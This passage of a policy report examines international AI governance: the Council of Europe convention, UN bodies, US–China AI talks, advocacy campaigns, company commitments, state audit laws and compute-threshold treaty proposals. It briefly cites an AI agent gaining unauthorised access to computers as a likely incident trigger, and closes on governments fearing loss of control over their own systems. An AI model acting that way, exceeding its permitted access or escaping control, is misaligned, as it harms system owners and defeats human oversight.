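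AI could also concentrate power within or between countries. A leader might use it to weaken courts and opponents at home, so an insecure democracy has the same reason to bind future governments on AI as it does on surveillance. The technology is already unevenly spread between countries. In 2024 the United States produced about 64 per cent of the AI models that the research organisation Epoch considered notable, and China about 24 per cent, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Chesterman stresses that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards.

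The closest earlier cases are the failed attempts to write international rules on monopolies, in which neither the United States nor the European Union would give up its own system. Governments have more at stake with AI because it can change the balance of military power, which a monopoly that overcharges customers usually does not. This gives weaker states more reason to want limits and leading states more reason to refuse them.

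Most countries have no leading AI developers, so they cannot offer to restrain them in exchange for similar restraint by other countries. They would have to bargain with something else, such as access to their markets or, in the case of the Netherlands, the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

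## What advocacy and outside scrutiny have achieved on AI

The first binding international treaty on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and is still not in force. Governments have also set up UN bodies to study and discuss AI, and the United States and China have begun to talk about its dangers. None of these arrangements can make a state or a company stop a project.

### What governments have agreed

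| Arrangement | Who belongs | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 21 signatories, of which only the EU is known to have ratified | A treaty that will bind its members once it enters into force |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to any state, under China's proposal | None in June 2026, when it had no charter |
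| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | A political agreement |
| White House accord | President Trump and six companies | A voluntary promise |

The Council of Europe says the convention will enter into force about three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so all three of the required member-state ratifications are still missing. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed, but China has not.

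Seven of the fifteen Council of Europe members that signed individually are candidates for EU membership, including Ukraine, Moldova and Albania. Their candidacy gives them a reason to sign regardless of their views on AI, just as earlier applicants had a reason to join human rights treaties.

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires members to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each member may apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its own AI Act. People should receive enough information to contest a decision that AI made about them, such as a rejection by a bank's software, but members must ensure this only as far as their domestic legal systems and other international obligations require.

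Within two years of joining, members must report on what they have done, and a conference of all members can make recommendations. The convention has no court. It leaves out national defence, lets members exempt national security, and mostly does not apply to research on systems that are not yet in use. The research exemption would exclude many internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.

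Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the slow ratification. A government can already claim credit for supporting the treaty by signing it, though it then has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification takes parliamentary time, and once the convention is in force, its conference could begin to define members' obligations. The sceptics' view that governments make promises that commit them to little explains the signatures well, but it explains the delay less well, because a treaty with no penalties should also be easy to ratify. Still, two years is not long compared with the nearly ten that the UN covenants needed.

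The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The panel summarises evidence on non-military AI and has no inspection powers. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's 40 experts when the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the proposal with fourteen other AI institutions and agreements and found that no established international body combined membership open to every state, no test of political values, and an agenda centred on development. As of June 2026, the organisation had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no secretariat, budget or voting rules.

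Their comparison uses an index that adds a body's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. The Chinese proposal scores +2 and the Council of Europe convention −1.5. Because openness raises the index, the finding that open bodies also favour development may be partly built into the measure. Still, there is real demand for an open body that favours development. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that a hundred states belonged to none of the seven most important AI initiatives, while only the G7 countries belonged to all of them.

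### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. They did so again during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

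In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that such a channel would first require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government could not warn its rival about an accident that a company had kept to itself. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

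The next exchange was due in November. Around 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, which is more general, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The understanding is broader than Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November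 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since one person approving a list of a thousand targets chosen by a machine could count as human involvement.

The same month in Geneva, the United States resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. A bilateral statement was much easier for it to accept, because no outside body would judge whether the United States had complied.

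### What followed the campaigns

Since 2023, campaigners have tried to slow or limit the most advanced AI mainly through open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, asked developers to pause for six months, but they did not. Governments responded to the wider alarm about AI by holding a safety summit in Britain that November, and several set up institutes to test models. But Chesterman points out that within two years the British and American institutes had new names, and the 2025 summit had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action". Many attendees thought it was more like a trade show.

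In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. With the deadline weeks away, governments have not reached such an agreement. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions comes closest, but it covers only two countries, and nobody has shown that the campaign influenced it.

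A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, to last until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The word "superintelligence" has since entered diplomacy, but Trump uses it for AI in general, which he wants the United States to lead, and not for the future system campaigners wanted to prohibit. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said it respected the American wording. Opponents of female genital mutilation gained support by renaming the practice, but here a government adopted the campaigners' word without adopting the ban they demanded.

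In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can be more persuasive than outside critics because they know what their companies are building, and companies need to keep them.

Companies have changed most visibly. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. The essay's title resembles that of the employees' letter, which makes it plausible that the employees influenced Amodei. But the Hugging Face attack happened in the same month as the letter and gave both companies a separate reason to reassure the public and lawmakers. Only testimony or internal records from the companies could show how much the letter and the attack each mattered.

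At the end of September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord followed months of campaigning and several serious incidents, so its cause is hard to establish. The companies may also have signed to head off stricter rules.

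**Domestic law** has a clearer history, and open letters played a smaller part in it. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. After they reported, legislators passed a narrower bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state, but does not require audits. Advocacy groups sponsored the 2025 bill and worked on its details. The legislature passed it about a week before the red lines campaign began, so neither that campaign nor the superintelligence statement can explain the vote. Illinois has since required outside audits, which California had dropped.

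Researchers could not confidently trace any effect on **treaties** to these campaigns. Some elected politicians do support a treaty. The European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Brussels Times reported the vote in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution does not oblige EU governments to negotiate.

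### What outsiders cannot easily examine

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety policy, but the policy may say little about how the developer runs its systems.

Military programmes are the best protected from outside scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and the UN panel's mandate all exclude them. An army can also secretly adapt a company's civilian model, so examining the original may reveal little about its military use.

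Model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, are hard to inspect for different reasons. An inspector cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights, so evaluators have to run it and observe its behaviour. Anyone who copies the weights also has most of what the developer spent heavily to create. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to restrict access, but they can also use it as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

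A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling. But a satellite photograph cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the building's location may not reveal who is using it. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely, partly because Chinese customers could use American chips in data centres in other countries.

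Much of the rest is trade secret, including training methods and the results of failed experiments. An evaluator may have to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing them. The public then learns that somebody examined the system but not necessarily what they found.

### Who can refuse, and at what price

| Form of scrutiny | Who can refuse | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own reports | The company, unless a law requires them | Bad publicity, or a fine where reporting is compulsory |
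| Outside evaluators inside the company | The company, which can limit access or end the arrangement | Criticism from the public and its own employees |
| Compulsory audits, as in Illinois | The company cannot lawfully refuse, but it can challenge the law | Penalties and the cost of a court case |
| EU examination | A foreign company, by leaving the EU market | Fines while it stays, or lost sales if it leaves |
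| Treaty inspection | Any state, by not joining or by turning inspectors away | Whatever the other members are willing to withhold |

Company reports are cheap and can contain details that outsiders would not think to request, but they let the company choose what to emphasise. California has made some reports compulsory. Even so, a regulator who relies on a company's description of an accident may not notice what the company left out.

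Evaluators who work inside a company can ask follow-up questions and look at raw records. The investigators whom OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack had six days, while evaluators with permanent access could see problems before an accident. But the company decides whether evaluators stay, so an organisation that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

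An audit requirement removes the company's right to refuse, though auditors whom a company chooses and pays may still be reluctant to offend it. American developers can also ask the federal government for help. President Trump prefers voluntary promises, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The future of the Illinois audits therefore depends partly on him.

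Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models against any company that offers such models in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or 15 million euros if that is higher, and can restrict the sale of a model or order its withdrawal. On paper, these powers make the EU the strongest outside examiner of American and Chinese developers.

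The EU can use its market to obtain information and ordinary precautions from AI developers, but not a sacrifice that a developer considers worth more than its European business. Suppose a company earns 100 billion euros a year, 15 billion of it in the EU, and the largest single fine it faces is 3 billion. It will probably accept a test that costs 1 billion, because that is less than either the fine or the sales it would lose by leaving. If the Commission instead demanded a delay that would let a rival overtake the company, at a cost of 20 billion, the company would do better to leave.

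A company can also withhold a particular product while selling others. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU because of uncertainty about EU rules. The AI Act also generally exempts research on models before they go on sale. If a developer uses its most capable model only internally, the threat of losing customers gives European officials much less influence over that model.

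### How a treaty could check compliance

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals that go beyond market access. Most would regulate any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The idea is that more computation usually produces a more capable model, and that inspectors can count the chips it requires. The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand.

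The table converts them into numbers of chips, at an assumed 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip. That is roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves in practice.

| Training operations | Where the threshold appears | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's proposal | Fewer than 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge's proposal | About 29 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues' proposal | About 290 |
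| 10²⁵ | PauseAI's proposal, and the EU's AI Act | About 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | About 29,000 |

Inspectors might be able to find a site with thousands of these chips, but they could not check every office that might contain one. A low threshold would cover more models, but governments would have to trust each other about most of them. Better algorithms also let developers build more capable systems with the same amount of computation, so a fixed limit gradually permits more capable systems. Some proposals would revise the threshold at least once a year, which would require governments to keep agreeing on how dangerous the technology had become.

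Finding a large training run is only the first step. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of the model, the developer's security and its management, and have the authority to pause development if the risk is unacceptable. But the British institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm.

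The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. For example, answering biology questions correctly is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. He would like tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a trial comparing novices with and without AI. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that their systems are safe, much as landmine campaigners demanded that armies explain why they needed mines. This requirement would protect the public better when the evidence is unclear, but governments that want the technology are less likely to accept it.

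A treaty can bind only the states that join, so members would need some way to penalize those that refuse. Withholding advanced chips is the obvious candidate because few companies can make them. The United States already withholds the best ones from China, but it does so to stay ahead, not to penalize unsafe development. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind. If it catches up, threatening to withhold chips will have little effect, so using the threat for commercial rivalry now could make it less useful for enforcing a safety treaty later.

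### How domestic law could lead to a treaty

The case for a gradual route starts with a country that imposes a costly rule on its own companies. Those companies then want their foreign competitors to face the same rule, and become allies of campaigners who want a treaty.

Foreign bribery is a good precedent. After investigations revealed that hundreds of American companies had made questionable payments, many to foreign officials, Congress made bribing foreign officials a crime in 1977. American exporters complained that they were losing contracts to competitors from countries such as Germany, where companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an international agreement, and the industrialised democracies signed one in 1997, twenty years after the American law. Moral objections helped produce that law, and the exporters' commercial interest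 then helped spread it to other countries.

Some of the same steps are visible in AI. California has disclosure rules, Illinois has audits, and the EU can apply its own rules to foreign companies. A developer that must satisfy several authorities may prefer one international standard. Governments could also build on domestic reporting laws to run an incident channel like the one Triolo described. By then, a treaty might add little to existing national law. Downs and his colleagues would call such a treaty shallow, but it could still help by extending the rules to states that had none.

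Governments could use market access to bring in reluctant countries. They could copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by banning the sale of AI systems that had not passed an agreed test. A large group of importing countries would have more influence than the EU alone. A ban would work best on companies with many foreign customers and worst on a government that builds AI mainly for its own armed forces.

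### When leading states see AI as a source of power

The case against this route is that neither Washington nor Beijing treats AI as an ordinary industry. Bessent says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their technological lead. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said in a panel discussion quoted by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks current relations may not allow much more than the limited results of the September summit.

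Events in November support him. Trump and Xi promised to cooperate on AI while their governments fought over the hardware it needs. The United States announced its restrictions on remote chip access three days before the two leaders met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and that the Shenzhen meeting ended without a major breakthrough.

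Companies subject to costly rules may also lobby to repeal them instead of lobbying for other countries to adopt them. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. After 1977, American exporters could ask for a weaker bribery law, but they could not easily argue for bribery in public. An AI developer can argue that a safety rule helps China, which many politicians consider a respectable argument. The EU is also under pressure, because in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. If the EU expects to lose more from tariffs than it gains from enforcing the AI Act, it may use its new powers cautiously.

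Earlier campaigns suggest that both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different rules. Like a member of the landmine treaty, a country that requires its developers to report accidents and test their models would protect its own people whatever its rivals did. Outsiders can check that such rules exist, as they can with trafficking laws. In the United States and Europe, campaigners can demand them through legislatures, courts and newspapers. A treaty on reporting and testing could therefore grow out of domestic law, much as the bribery agreement did.

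A limit on how capable AI may become lacks most of these advantages. Each leading state would fear losing its position if the other cheated. Advocacy would also put less pressure on China than on its rival, because Chinese citizens have far less freedom to organise against their government's plans. The nearest precedent for such a sacrifice is Britain's campaign against the slave trade, which had the support of the Dissenters, a bloc of voters that neither main party could do without. Signing an open letter requires no sacrifice from most people, and the AI campaigns have yet to show that many voters would abandon a party over this issue. The employees come closest to the Dissenters because they can withhold work the companies need, but they are few, and other people may be willing to take their jobs.

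A government that sees AI as a source of power could still accept a limit if it came to fear losing control of its own systems more than falling behind, so campaigners may not have to persuade the leading states to value AI less. Outside scrutiny might help create that fear where it is justified, but only if evaluators can publish what they find and officials in both leading states trust the evidence.
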